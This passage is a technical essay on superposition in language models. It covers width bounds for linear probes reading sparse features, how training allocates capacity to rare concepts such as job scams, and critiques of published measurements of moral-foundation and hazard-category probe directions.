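Their second theorem shows that no choice of directions and linear probes can do much better as the number of features grows, because the width must be at least of order (k²/ln k) ln(m/k). The proof assumes a narrower layer and finds k features that together make some probe fail.

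1. Put every probe's reading of every single feature into an m × m table. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1. The table has rank at most d, because all the readings pass through d numbers.
2. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon gives a minimum rank for any table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere. If d is below that minimum, some entry off the diagonal must exceed ε/k. This holds for the whole table and also for the part belonging to any group of m/(4k + 1) features, which is about 5,000 in the example model.
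3. Every group of that size therefore contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, turns this into a minimum number of interfering pairs overall. There are so many that at least one probe must pick up more than ε/k from each of 2k features.
4. At least k of those 2k features interfere in the same direction. In a text that contains just these k, the total interference exceeds ε.

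The theorem requires ε to be larger than k^1.5 × √(5/m). For the example model this is 0.79, so an error of 0.5 isn't covered. A second version for yes-or-no features does apply, since it only requires k to be below √m, or 1,000. In this version, the same lower bound on the width holds even if a reading only has to be above its feature's threshold when the feature is present and not above it otherwise, with no margin. Adding a bias or an activation function that always increases with its input doesn't lower this bound. However, the bounds contain an unspecified constant, so they don't give a minimum number of dimensions for the example model.

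A width of 550,000 is certainly enough, but a much smaller one may also work. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact test for thresholds. The worst text contains the k features with the largest positive overlaps if the feature being tested is absent, and the k − 1 features with the most negative overlaps if it is present. For vectors of length 1, a working threshold exists exactly when the absolute values of all these overlaps sum to less than 1.

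A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions pass this test for up to six active features. For 50 active features, they would need roughly 180,000 dimensions. The best case is an equiangular tight frame, in which all overlaps have the same size and the directions cover the space evenly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues work out its exact limit, which would be 32 active features at a width of 4,096. Guaranteeing 50 would take about 9,700 dimensions. Such frames exist only for particular combinations of m and d, and no one has shown that a language model learns anything close to one. In Borobia and colleagues' measurements, trained matrices did worse than random ones here too. They needed 4 to 40 fewer active features to reach the point where some feature is certain to be undetectable by any linear probe.

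| What the reading has to achieve | Width | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse search, typical inputs | 2k ln(m/k) | 990 |
| Probes with the best threshold, typical inputs | 2k(√(ln m) + √(ln k))² | 3,240 |
| Probes with a threshold of 0.5, typical inputs | 8k ln m | 5,530 |
| Probes within 0.5 of the truth, every combination, random directions | 4k² ln m / ε² | 550,000 |

The standards differ in how interference adds up. Over a random selection of k features, the interference largely cancels and grows as √k, so the width must grow in proportion to k. In the worst combination, all the overlaps point the same way and the interference grows as k, so the width must grow as k². Sparse search doesn't need this k² growth even for the worst combination, because it accounts for the overlaps instead of treating them as noise.

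### More features or more active features

All four widths depend on m only through its logarithm. If the example model had to represent Claude's 3,307 values on top of its million features, ln m would rise from 13.816 to 13.819, and the width required at a threshold of 0.5 would grow by about one dimension. Adding all 260,000 distinct rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101 would take 92 more dimensions, or 35 with the best threshold. A long list of values therefore adds few dimensions, as long as the values are rarely active and their directions are no closer to each other than random ones.

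Extra active features require much more width. Doubling k from 50 to 100 roughly doubles the width needed for typical inputs and quadruples the width in the last row of the table, to 2.2 million. If the width stays at 4,096, the number of errors rises sharply.

| Active features | False alarms per activation vector (width 4,096, threshold 0.5) | Width needed, best threshold | Width needed, threshold 0.5 |
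|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.00008 | 1,520 | 2,760 |
| 50 | 3 | 3,240 | 5,530 |
| 100 | 690 | 6,880 | 11,050 |
| 150 | 4,500 | 10,640 | 16,580 |

The conclusion that 4,096 dimensions are enough assumes that k, the number of active features, is 50, which was a design choice in the Llama-3.1-8B dictionaries. The Gemma dictionaries, which average between 59 and 141 active features, suggest higher values. With a million features in total, 59 active ones would need 3,900 dimensions at the best threshold, and 141 would need almost 10,000. If the higher counts are right, a layer with 4,096 dimensions is too narrow for a threshold to read a million randomly arranged features reliably.

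Those counts also do not exactly match the k in the formulas. An autoencoder may split one feature into several entries or miss some features. The formulas also assume that every active feature has a strength of 1. If strengths vary, interference depends on the sum of their squares, so a feature three times as strong as the others interferes as much as nine of them. Interference affects faint features most. Halving a feature's strength halves its distance from the threshold, which has the same effect as quadrupling the number of active features. A monitor looking for a hazard that a request only hints at would then face the equivalent of k = 200.

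### An estimate for Llama 2

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates that Llama 2 7B, which also has a width of 4,096, has room for about 40 million nearly perpendicular directions. The estimate is based on the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent its 32,000 tokens before the first layer. Guha computed the cosine similarity of every pair and took the mean plus two standard deviations, 0.0645, as the model's limit on overlap between unrelated directions.

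In simulations with random vectors, the largest number of directions with no overlap above this tolerance, ε, was about e^(dε²/3.03), or 277 for Llama 2. The model has 32,000 embeddings, so Guha concluded that training packs directions far more tightly than chance does. To find out how tightly they can be packed, Guha used an optimiser to push up to 32,000 vectors apart and fitted a formula to the largest overlap that remained. This formula gives the figure of 40 million.

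However, the comparison with 277 mixes up two quantities. The formula limits the largest overlap, whereas some pairs of embeddings exceed the tolerance. If the similarities follow a bell curve, 2.3% of pairs exceed it, or about 12 million. The embeddings therefore don't meet the condition under which only 277 directions fit.

Applying the same method to random vectors confirms the problem. In 4,096 dimensions, their overlaps have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, so the tolerance is 0.031 no matter how many vectors there are. At that tolerance, the random-vector formula gives a capacity of about four, so a million untrained random vectors would seem to exceed that capacity by a factor of 250,000. Having more embeddings than the formula allows is therefore not evidence of efficient packing. If anything, Llama 2's embeddings overlap more than random vectors do, since their tolerance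 is twice as large.

The estimate of 40 million is also uncertain because it extrapolates to over 1,000 times as many vectors as Guha simulated, and a simpler formula that fits the simulations almost as well gives about 2 billion. Guha calls the absolute values unreliable, recommends using the measure to compare models, and notes that features may not have the same geometry as embeddings.

The estimate also leaves out k, the number of features active at once. If 40 million directions had no overlap above 0.0645, Ivanitskiy and colleagues' test would guarantee correct thresholds only for combinations of up to eight active features. For larger combinations, whether correct thresholds exist would depend on how the overlaps add up.

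### Detecting that two norms apply at once

Some verdicts, like the one on the waiter drinking soda at work, require a model to detect two features together. The simplest detector uses the sum of the two features' vectors as its probe. Its output is about 2 if both features are present, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out the pair. But interference now comes through two vectors, which raises the interference's typical size from 0.11 to 0.16, while the threshold is still only 0.5 above the output for one feature. In the example model, a detector for one pair gives a false alarm in about one in 1,500 texts that contain exactly one of the two features, compared with a rate of one in 330,000 for a single-feature detector.

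Li and colleagues calculate the width needed to read all pairs of features correctly. The example model has 500 billion pairs and would need 13,000 dimensions with a threshold of 1.5, or 9,300 with the best common threshold. That is two to three times the width needed to read single features. An error is most likely when a present feature that happens to read high is paired with the absent feature that reads highest. The choice of threshold matters even more for pairs than for single features. In one of their simulations, with 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, every pair was read correctly in 3,984 of 4,096 trials with the better threshold, but in only two with a threshold of 1.5.

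A network could instead first apply a separate threshold to each feature and then combine the resulting yes-or-no values. This would take no more width than reading single features, but it would need a separate neuron for each of the million features. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many probes as neurons.

The results of computing on pairs of features also take up space in the activation vector. Fifty active features form 1,225 pairs. If a layer wrote every pair into a new activation vector as a separate feature, the vector would need a width of about 150,000 by Li and colleagues' formula. So a network has to compute only some of the pairs, and its weights have to encode which ones.

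Shi and colleagues explain a limit that Micah Adler and Nir Shavit derived from this requirement in 2024. A network design that can compute any ordered list of p pairs, depending on how its weights are set, needs on the order of p ln p bits in those weights to specify the list. For a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision, p is therefore at most an unknown constant times d²/ln d, which is about two million for d = 4,096. By contrast, the number of features that the same layer can represent grows exponentially with d.

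By this measure, a large collection of norms could fit. If each of the 260,000 distinct rules of thumb depended on one pair of features, specifying their order would take about 4.3 million bits, and a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. It is less clear whether a network can reach the limit. Adler and Shavit's construction comes close when at most two features are active, but for a larger number of active features, k, the network it requires grows by a factor of at least k × 2ᵏ, which makes the construction useless at k = 50.

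Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that computes, for every pair of features at once, whether both are active. Each neuron is connected to a random set of features and responds if at least two of them are active. To detect a pair, a probe averages the neurons connected to both features, which mostly evens out accidental responses to other features. The number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of ln m, where m is the number of features, but Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor (log₂ m)⁸ alone is 25 billion for a million features. Hänni and colleagues also found that sufficiently wide random layers already make all pairs readable, so a successful probe for "waiter and at work" doesn't show that training taught the model this combination.

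Whether training produces such shared circuits seems to depend on how it penalises errors. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which 50 neurons had to apply a simple nonlinear function to each of 100 features. In an early result, the neurons seemed to handle more than 50 features, but a later study traced this advantage to an accidental mixing of the features in the training target, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half of the features well and ignored the rest. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100 features about equally, using five to seven neurons for each feature and sharing each neuron among 10 to 12 features.

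## Similar concepts and rare concepts

The widths in the previous section assume that the features' directions are unrelated and that every feature matters equally to training. Neither assumption holds for values and hazards. Privacy and confidentiality are closely related, so a model may well give them similar directions, and similar concepts need more width to tell apart. Job scams that charge applicants a fee are a tiny share of any training text, however much harm each one does, and training tends to give rare concepts less of the available width.

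### The cost of similarity

Privacy is a person's interest in controlling information about themselves. Confidentiality is the duty not to pass on information entrusted to you. A doctor who gossips about a patient violates both. Someone who posts a stranger's home address violates privacy without betraying any trust, and an employee who leaks a supplier's price list breaches confidentiality without revealing anything personal.

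Suppose a text involves either privacy or confidentiality, but not both, and the model must determine which. Let the two concepts' representation vectors, a for privacy and b for confidentiality, have length 1 and cosine similarity c. A natural probe is the difference a − b, with a threshold of zero.

1. The probe reads 1 − c if the text is about privacy and −(1 − c) if it is about confidentiality. The signal is therefore 1 − c.
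2. The squared length of the probe is 1 + 1 − 2c, or 2(1 − c).
3. Each of the k other active features adds a random overlap with a variance of 2(1 − c)/d. The interference is typically √(2(1 − c)k/d).
4. Dividing the signal by the interference gives √((1 − c)d/2k).

To keep this ratio constant as c rises, the width has to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − c). This is because the signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − c, while the shorter probe reduces interference only in proportion to √(1 − c).

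| Cosine c | Width needed, compared with unrelated concepts | Width as reliable as 4,096 for unrelated concepts | Mix-ups in the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 1 in 13 billion |
| 0.26 | 1.35 | 5,535 | 1 in 54 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8,192 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20,480 | 1 in 475 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 81,920 | 1 in 13 |

At a cosine of 0.26, similarity has almost no practical effect. At 0.95, the example model would confuse privacy with confidentiality in one text out of 13. It would still detect that one of the two was involved about as reliably as it detects any single feature, because the overlap doesn't make a probe along a + b less accurate. The error would only show up where the two concepts require different answers.

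Step 3 assumes that overlaps with other features are random in size and sign. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) measured these overlaps in toy networks whose vectors all had the same length. When features far outnumbered dimensions, their variance was close to the 1/d that the derivation assumes.

The width a network needs to tell two similar concepts apart depends on the length of the difference between their vectors, which the cosine alone doesn't determine. In Garg and colleagues' construction with cosines of 0.9, the representation vectors have a length of √10. The difference between two of them is then as long as the difference between two unrelated vectors of length 1, so telling them apart takes no extra width. The cosines that researchers have measured between moral concepts (given in the next section) therefore need to be read together with the vectors'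 lengths.

### Overlap between concepts that occur together

The derivation treats all contributions from other features as noise. But if two concepts usually appear together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, so an overlap between them can improve the readings.

In the extreme case, privacy and confidentiality appear in exactly the same texts. If both concepts have the same vector, of length 1/√2 (about 0.71), and that vector is also the probe for each, then each concept adds 0.5 to both readings. When they appear together, both readings are 1, so one dimension represents the two concepts without error. But a leaked price list involves only confidentiality, so both readings are 0.5, and no probe can identify which concept is present.

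Prieto and colleagues looked for this effect in the network they trained on lists of 10,000 common words, in which "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas". They used about 1.8 million chunks of text, each 20 lines or paragraphs long. The network compressed each chunk's list to a much shorter vector. It then reconstructed the list using the same weights, a bias for each word and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The features were the words themselves, so the researchers knew all of them in advance.

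At a width of 200, the words' directions clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The penalty favours overlap because giving every word a separate direction takes 10,000 vectors of length about 1, whose squared lengths total about 10,000. If the network instead projects the words onto a few shared directions, the total is only the width. The twelve months lay around a circle, no two of them perpendicular, and a linear decoder still recovered 98% of their variance.

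This arrangement can lose rare words when they appear without their usual context. "Beatles" and the members' surnames were too rare to get nearly independent directions. In real chunks of text, the network still recovered more than half of their variance because other words in the chunk pointed to the band. When one of these names was the only word in the list, the network recovered almost none of its variance. A model that detects a value mostly from its usual context could likewise miss it in an unusual one.

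### The toy model of 2022

Prieto and colleagues took their network from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard that started much of the work on how networks fit features into too few dimensions. The original used invented features. Each was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezed them into a narrower vector and reconstructed them, and training minimised

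loss = Σ Iᵢ (zᵢ − zᵢ′)²,

where zᵢ is the feature's true strength, zᵢ′ is the reconstruction and Iᵢ is an importance that the researchers chose.

The network could drop a feature (give it a representation vector of length zero), give it a dimension of its own, or store it in superposition. With five features in two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the rest. When they were zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped only the least important. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

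The smallest case, two features in one dimension, can be worked out by hand if the features are simply present or absent. Let each be present with probability p, independently, and let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I. The options have these expected losses:

| Arrangement | When it makes errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the second feature | whenever the second is present | I × p |
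| Drop the first feature | whenever the first is present | p |
| Store both in opposite directions | only when both are present | (1 + I) × p² |

Shi and colleagues do this calculation for features of equal importance, where sharing a dimension is better as long as p is below one half. When importance is unequal, sharing is better if I lies between p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p. That range is 0.11 to 9 if each feature is present in 10% of inputs, and 0.01 to 99 if each is present in 1%. Sparse features can therefore share a dimension even when one matters far more than the other. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a wide range of importances and found similarly abrupt changes from one arrangement to another.

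When one feature in the pentagon was made more common, the other four moved away from it. When it was made about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and rearranged the rest into two opposite pairs. Neighbouring features in a pentagon raise each other's readings, so keeping the rare feature caused errors whenever one of its neighbours was active, but helped only on the few occasions when the feature itself was present.

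When features always occurred together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room, it placed them side by side, and with even less, it merged them into one direction, (a + b)/√2, which lost the difference between them. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. For such a pair, c is −1, so the formula 1/(1 − c) gives half the width that unrelated concepts need.

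These results come from very small networks, and Shi and colleagues point out that training may not have reached the best possible arrangements. Superposition also doesn't always sort features so neatly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the experiment with 160 features in 20 dimensions, each absent 99% of the time. Every feature received only about 0.08 of a dimension, so all of them counted as dropped under the study's cut-off. Yet all 160 had long representation vectors, and the network reconstructed them fairly well by letting each overlap slightly with many others.

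### How training divides up the width

The fraction of a dimension that a feature receives has an exact definition. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call it the feature's capacity:

Cᵢ = (aᵢ · aᵢ)² / Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ)², summed over all features j, including i itself.

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension the network devotes to representing it. This is 1 if the feature's vector is perpendicular to all the others, and it falls as the vectors overlap. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, d, so giving one feature more can mean giving others less. At the lowest loss, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small increase would reduce the loss by less than that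 amount, and it gets a full dimension if the last small increase would still reduce the loss by more.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network with a quadratic activation function and independent, equally frequent features. With the example model's numbers (a million features, each active once in 20,000 inputs), their formulas give one feature the following shares when every other feature has an importance of 1.

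| Importance of the feature | Share of a dimension |
|---|---|
| below 0.024 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 238 or more | 1 |

Between the two extremes, a feature's share is almost proportional to its importance, which here means only how much the feature helps reduce the training loss. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), which uses the same framework, describes importance as a mixture of a feature's frequency, its usefulness for prediction and its relevance to the task.

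### Features of unequal frequency

Guo and colleagues studied the effect of feature frequency in much larger versions of the toy model. They gave all features the same importance so that only width and frequency mattered. With 10,000 equally frequent features and 50 active on average, narrow networks represented some features and dropped others, even though nothing distinguished them. The number of represented features rose smoothly with width, and networks with a width of about 350 or more represented all of them.

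The change comes from two competing costs. Dropping a feature causes an error each time it appears, and that error doesn't depend on the width. Representing it adds interference, which decreases as the layer gets wider. The costs are of similar size at a width on the order of

k ln(m/k).

This is about 265 for their network and 500 for the example model. If all million features were equally frequent, a 4,096-dimensional layer would thus be well past the point where training drops features.

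Guo and colleagues also found that differences in how common features are affect which ones a network represents. The network represented features roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common, and needed a wider layer to represent them all. Even then, common features occupied more dimensions and suffered less interference than rare ones. The average loss fell as frequencies became more unequal, so a developer who watched only the loss would see an improvement while the rarest features were still missing.

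The theory is only approximate when frequencies are as uneven as in real text. In one of the main experiments, the most common feature was six times as frequent as the rarest. When frequency declined much more steeply, the features no longer split into a represented group and a dropped one, and their vectors varied continuously in length. Prieto and colleagues' network gives an idea of the effect with real word frequencies. At a width of 800, a linear decoder could recover at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that level, and about 5,400 of the 10,000 words were in neither group.

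### A rare hazard that is costly to miss

Suppose that recruitment comes up in one training text in a thousand and the fee-charging job scam in one in a million. If recognising either one improves the model's predictions by the same amount per text, recognising recruitment reduces the training loss a thousand times as much. A model trained to predict text gets the same penalty for a badly predicted word in a scam as in a recipe, however much money the scam's victims lose.

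*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Ordinary training provides these for frequent features, but a rare, critical hazard gets one only if developers change the loss or the data.

Developers can reweight the loss by multiplying the error on scam texts by some factor. A factor of 1,000 would make the scam count as much as recruitment. Doing this for one hazard takes almost no capacity from the rest of the model, since even a full dimension is only one of 4,096. A full dimension for each of CatQA's 55 hazard subcategories would use 1.3% of the width. Doing the same for all 3,307 of Claude's values would use 81%, and the rest of the million features would have to share the remaining 19%. Reweighting can therefore protect a short list of priorities but not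 every value somebody might care about.

Reweighting the scam texts has the same average effect as repeating them, so it can't show the model new kinds of scam, as additional examples can. Both methods train the model as if scams were more common than they are in real traffic, so developers may have to raise the detection threshold afterwards to avoid flagging honest adverts.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained tiny transformers of width 4 on 12 kinds of sequence, four of which were under-represented. They measured each kind's overlap as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other. The four kinds had above-average overlap when they were scarce, but as the researchers added examples of them, it fell towards the average of about 0.8.

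They then trained Olmo-1B, an open language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. With more 4chan text, the model became better at detecting toxic language. Probes on its attention heads were also more accurate on average when a quarter of the data came from 4chan than when none did, but only by about one percentage point, and adding the forum text increased the total amount of training data. The model also produced more toxic text until the researchers steered it away from doing so. For a hazard such as weapons instructions, developers would have to weigh better recognition against the chance of teaching the model the instructions.

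Adding a few examples of a rare concept may not help a model learn it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that models learned almost nothing from a small, fact-rich dataset until its share of the training data passed a threshold that depended on the model's size. Below the threshold, a model reduces its loss more by using its limited capacity for other data. The study's remedies were to keep only a random part of the dataset, so that each remaining fact came up more often, or to add shorter restatements of the facts. By analogy, a developer with little room for scam examples might do better to cover a few types of scam thoroughly than to include one example of every type.

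### Covering rare cases with common features

A rare hazard may not need a direction of its own, however, if it is a combination of common concepts. A job scam, for example, consists of a job offer, a request for payment and a promise that is too good to be true. All three are common in ordinary text, so the network is likely to learn to represent them well, and a later layer can detect the combination. The same applies to norms that combine a few common conditions.

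The Beatles experiment partly supports the objection. In 81% of the test chunks that contained "Beatles", the reconstruction was better with the surrounding words than for the name alone. But this improvement depends on recognising typical surroundings. A scammer who avoids the usual phrases removes that evidence, and an honest training provider that charges a fee supplies most of the same evidence as a scam.

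Combining features requires each of them to be readable, and detecting a pair takes two to three times as much width as detecting a single feature. Combining features doesn't help when the parts are themselves rare, as with a hazard recognisable only from the name of an obscure chemical. Low frequency in the training data is probably a minor problem for hazards made of common parts. For hazards with rare parts, developers can't rely on general features to compensate, and a test set of typical examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because context helps most with those examples.

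## Values and hazards measured inside language models

The limits described so far apply to idealised features, whose directions are random or chosen by a theorist. Researchers have also measured the directions of moral concepts and kinds of harm in real language models, in sets of five to 55. These directions usually overlap much more than random ones would. Some of the overlap comes from the models themselves, and some from the harmless texts that researchers choose for comparison.

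### Six moral foundations

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The revised list of foundations splits fairness into equality and proportionality and leaves out liberty. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048.

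Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The probes were trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other eight. All six reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, although a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

Each probe only had to separate moral sentences from their neutral counterparts, not one moral foundation from another. A "care" probe that responded to every moral sentence would therefore have scored just as well on a test of care. The angles between the probes are more informative than these scores. If all six probes had detected only general moral content, the cosines between them would be close to 1.

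In the eighth layer, the mean cosine between pairs of probes was 0.26, ranging from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. So the probes differ, but they share a component. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the procedure with sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic to test whether probes for any six concepts would share one. The mean cosine for these was 0.013.

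The procedure therefore doesn't produce the shared component, but that component may not be specific to morality. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and the controls included only one emotional concept, so they can't show whether several emotional concepts would overlap in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson calls this the main open question.

The formula 1/(1 − c) uses the cosine between representation vectors, but 0.26 is the cosine between probes. The two can differ even in sign, as they did for cat and happy, so the 35% extra width that the formula gives for 0.26, relative to unrelated concepts, may not hold. Reblitz-Richardson also subtracted the average neutral activation from the average moral one, which comes closer to a representation vector. In the first layer, this raised the mean cosine from 0.22 to 0.41, which would make the extra width about 70%. All these directions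 were rescaled to length 1, so the cosines don't show whether long vectors offset some of the overlap.

Small samples also add random error to the estimated directions. This error makes two directions look more perpendicular than they are, so the true cosines are probably higher. The errors seem to be large. In the 7B version of OLMo-2, Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions from published vignettes, five per foundation. The two directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, whereas different foundations within one dataset had mean cosines of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The care direction from one dataset was therefore typically closer to that dataset's fairness direction than to the other dataset's care direction, so a developer could not yet use such a direction as a general-purpose detector of care.

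### Dilemmas

Many norms settle a conflict between two values. Reblitz-Richardson used 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of moral foundations. One sets care against authority: a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. If a model represented this conflict by adding its care and authority vectors, a probe for such dilemmas should lie mostly in the plane that the care and authority probes span.

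On average, only 11.8% of a dilemma probe's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the two foundations in conflict, even at the best layer for each pair. Planes spanned by two uninvolved foundations captured 4.4%. The two foundations in conflict contributed about equally, and dilemmas that shared a foundation had more similar probes (mean cosine 0.27) than those that didn't (0.20). Using all six foundations instead of two raised the captured share of squared length only from 9.1% to 10.9%, averaged over layers.

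Reblitz-Richardson takes the remaining 88% as a sign that the model represents the conflict itself. That would matter for capacity, because each conflict between values would then need its own directions. But writing style and random error could also explain some of the 88%. The dilemmas are very short stories while the foundation sentences are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson attributes part of the difference to style. Each dilemma probe also had only 16 training pairs, so random error probably makes up much of its direction, and no foundation could account for that part. The reported accuracy of 94% is rough too, because each dilemma had only four test pairs. The comparison with uninvolved foundations is good evidence that a dilemma's direction partly reflects the foundations in conflict, but the 88% is only an upper bound on the share that represents the conflict itself.

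### Moral foundations in everyday writing

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested directions on text written for other purposes. They studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were versions of the same models trained to follow instructions.

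The researchers started from published vignettes for five moral foundations, excluding liberty, and used GPT-5 mini to expand them to about 200 scenarios per foundation. Human experts reviewed the new scenarios. For each foundation, the researchers averaged the activations for its scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios that merely break a convention. They then measured how far human-labelled Reddit posts lay along the resulting direction.

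In all seven base models, posts about a foundation scored only slightly higher than non-moral posts. Separation was measured by AUC, the probability that a random post about the foundation scores higher than a random non-moral one, so guessing gives 0.5. The median over the base models was 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty. The best base model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.66 over the five foundations. These figures are somewhat too high because the team used the same posts to choose the layer with the largest separation.

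The gap between 0.6 and the perfect scores in OLMo may come from the text rather than the models. Reddit posts vary far more than matched sentence pairs, and the directions came from a different kind of text. A probe trained on Reddit posts might do much better. But a monitor for a deployed model has the same problem, since users don't write like the people who prepared its training examples.

Yu and colleagues also compared the foundations with each other. Loyalty and authority were almost indistinguishable in all 14 models. Their scores differed by only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations, which for bell-shaped scores means picking the right one of two posts 52 to 58% of the time. Authority and sanctity differed by 0.82 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which corresponds to 72%. Loyalty and authority were also the closest pair in Reblitz-Richardson's layer, so the result holds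 across different models and texts. It would be a problem for anyone who wanted a model to treat the two values differently when they conflict, as when a soldier disobeys an order so as not to abandon a wounded comrade.

Psychologists often group care and fairness together as protecting individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding groups. Neither study found this grouping. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity stood apart from everything else. (Reblitz-Richardson's significance test could not have detected the grouping, because six foundations can be split into two threes in only ten ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1.)

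The moral foundations also seem to consist of narrower features. Sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress, both close to the care direction. In 17 of 20 cases across four of the models, steering with the ten features closest to a foundation changed answers to a moral questionnaire more than steering with the whole direction did. A label such as "care" may therefore be too broad for counting the concepts a model keeps separate.

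In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering with the whole direction changed the questionnaire score for that foundation roughly in proportion to the steering strength. It also shifted answers about other values and political views, consistent with the link psychologists have found between the binding foundations and conservatism.

### How a shared baseline creates overlap

Each of these directions is the difference between two groups of texts, so it depends as much on the choice of neutral texts as on the choice of moral ones. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by comparing six non-moral concepts with the same 40 neutral statements, rather than giving each concept its own matched neutral statements. The mean cosine between the resulting directions was 0.53, twice the value for the moral foundations.

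Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same number. Let u and v be the average activations for two unrelated concepts and n the average for the neutral texts, and suppose that the three vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The two concept directions are u − n and v − n. Their dot product is

(u − n) · (v − n) = u·v − u·n − n·v + n·n = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1.

Each direction has a squared length of 2, so the cosine is ½. The concepts have nothing in common, and their overlap comes entirely from subtracting the same n twice. If each concept had its own neutral texts, the last term would be the product of two different averages. Matched twins largely remove what those averages have in common.

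A related formula converts the mean cosine into a statement about dimensions. Take r directions of length 1, each pair with cosine c, and add them up. Each direction has a dot product of 1 + (r − 1)c with the sum, and the sum's squared length is r times that number. The share of each direction's squared length that lies along the sum is therefore

[1 + (r − 1)c] / r.

| Six directions | Neutral texts | Mean cosine | Share along one axis |
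|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral concepts | matched twins | 0.013 | 0.18 |
| Moral foundations | matched twins | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Non-moral concepts | one shared set | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The formula reproduces the measured shares in the table to within 0.01. A finding that "one axis dominates" is therefore the same finding as a high mean cosine, and a shared baseline biases both in the same way.

This also weakens Reblitz-Richardson's check with the published vignettes. Reblitz-Richardson counts the positive cosines as a replication, but the check's shared neutral baseline alone would have made them positive.

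### Fifty-five hazards and one direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of CatQA's 55 hazard subcategories, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the probes on the output of its attention steps. The probes averaged about 90% test accuracy.

The 55 probe directions were almost the same. In every layer but one, a single axis accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. If the probes have similar lengths, the formula above gives a mean cosine of about 0.95. At face value, a model that separates employment scams from weapons this poorly would need 20 times the width it needs for unrelated concepts.

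That conclusion is unreliable because of how the probes were trained. Each of the 55 probes learned from ten harmful prompts and a shared set of ten harmless ones. The harmful prompts all came from CatQA, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. A probe could therefore use any difference between the two collections, such as topic or phrasing, and those differences would be the same for every probe. As in OLMo, no probe had to distinguish one hazard from another.

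Reblitz-Richardson's control explains only part of the effect, since a shared neutral set raised the cosine to 0.53, well short of 0.95. For a cosine of 0.95, the part that all the directions share must be more than four times as long as the part specific to each hazard. That large shared part could come from using two very different collections of prompts or from a strong general representation of harm in the model. A comparison with one generic baseline can't separate their contributions.

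Several of Shah and colleagues' results suggest that the probes picked up more than harm. The researchers listed the words that scored highest on each probe in a separate set of texts. The top ten words for weapons in one layer and the top ten for data theft in a later layer had nine in common, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". When the researchers clustered the probes, the clusters matched CatQA's 11 categories no better than chance. When they combined the probes into one detector and tested it on harmful requests and maths problems from other collections, its accuracy averaged 65% across the layers, compared with 50% for guessing.

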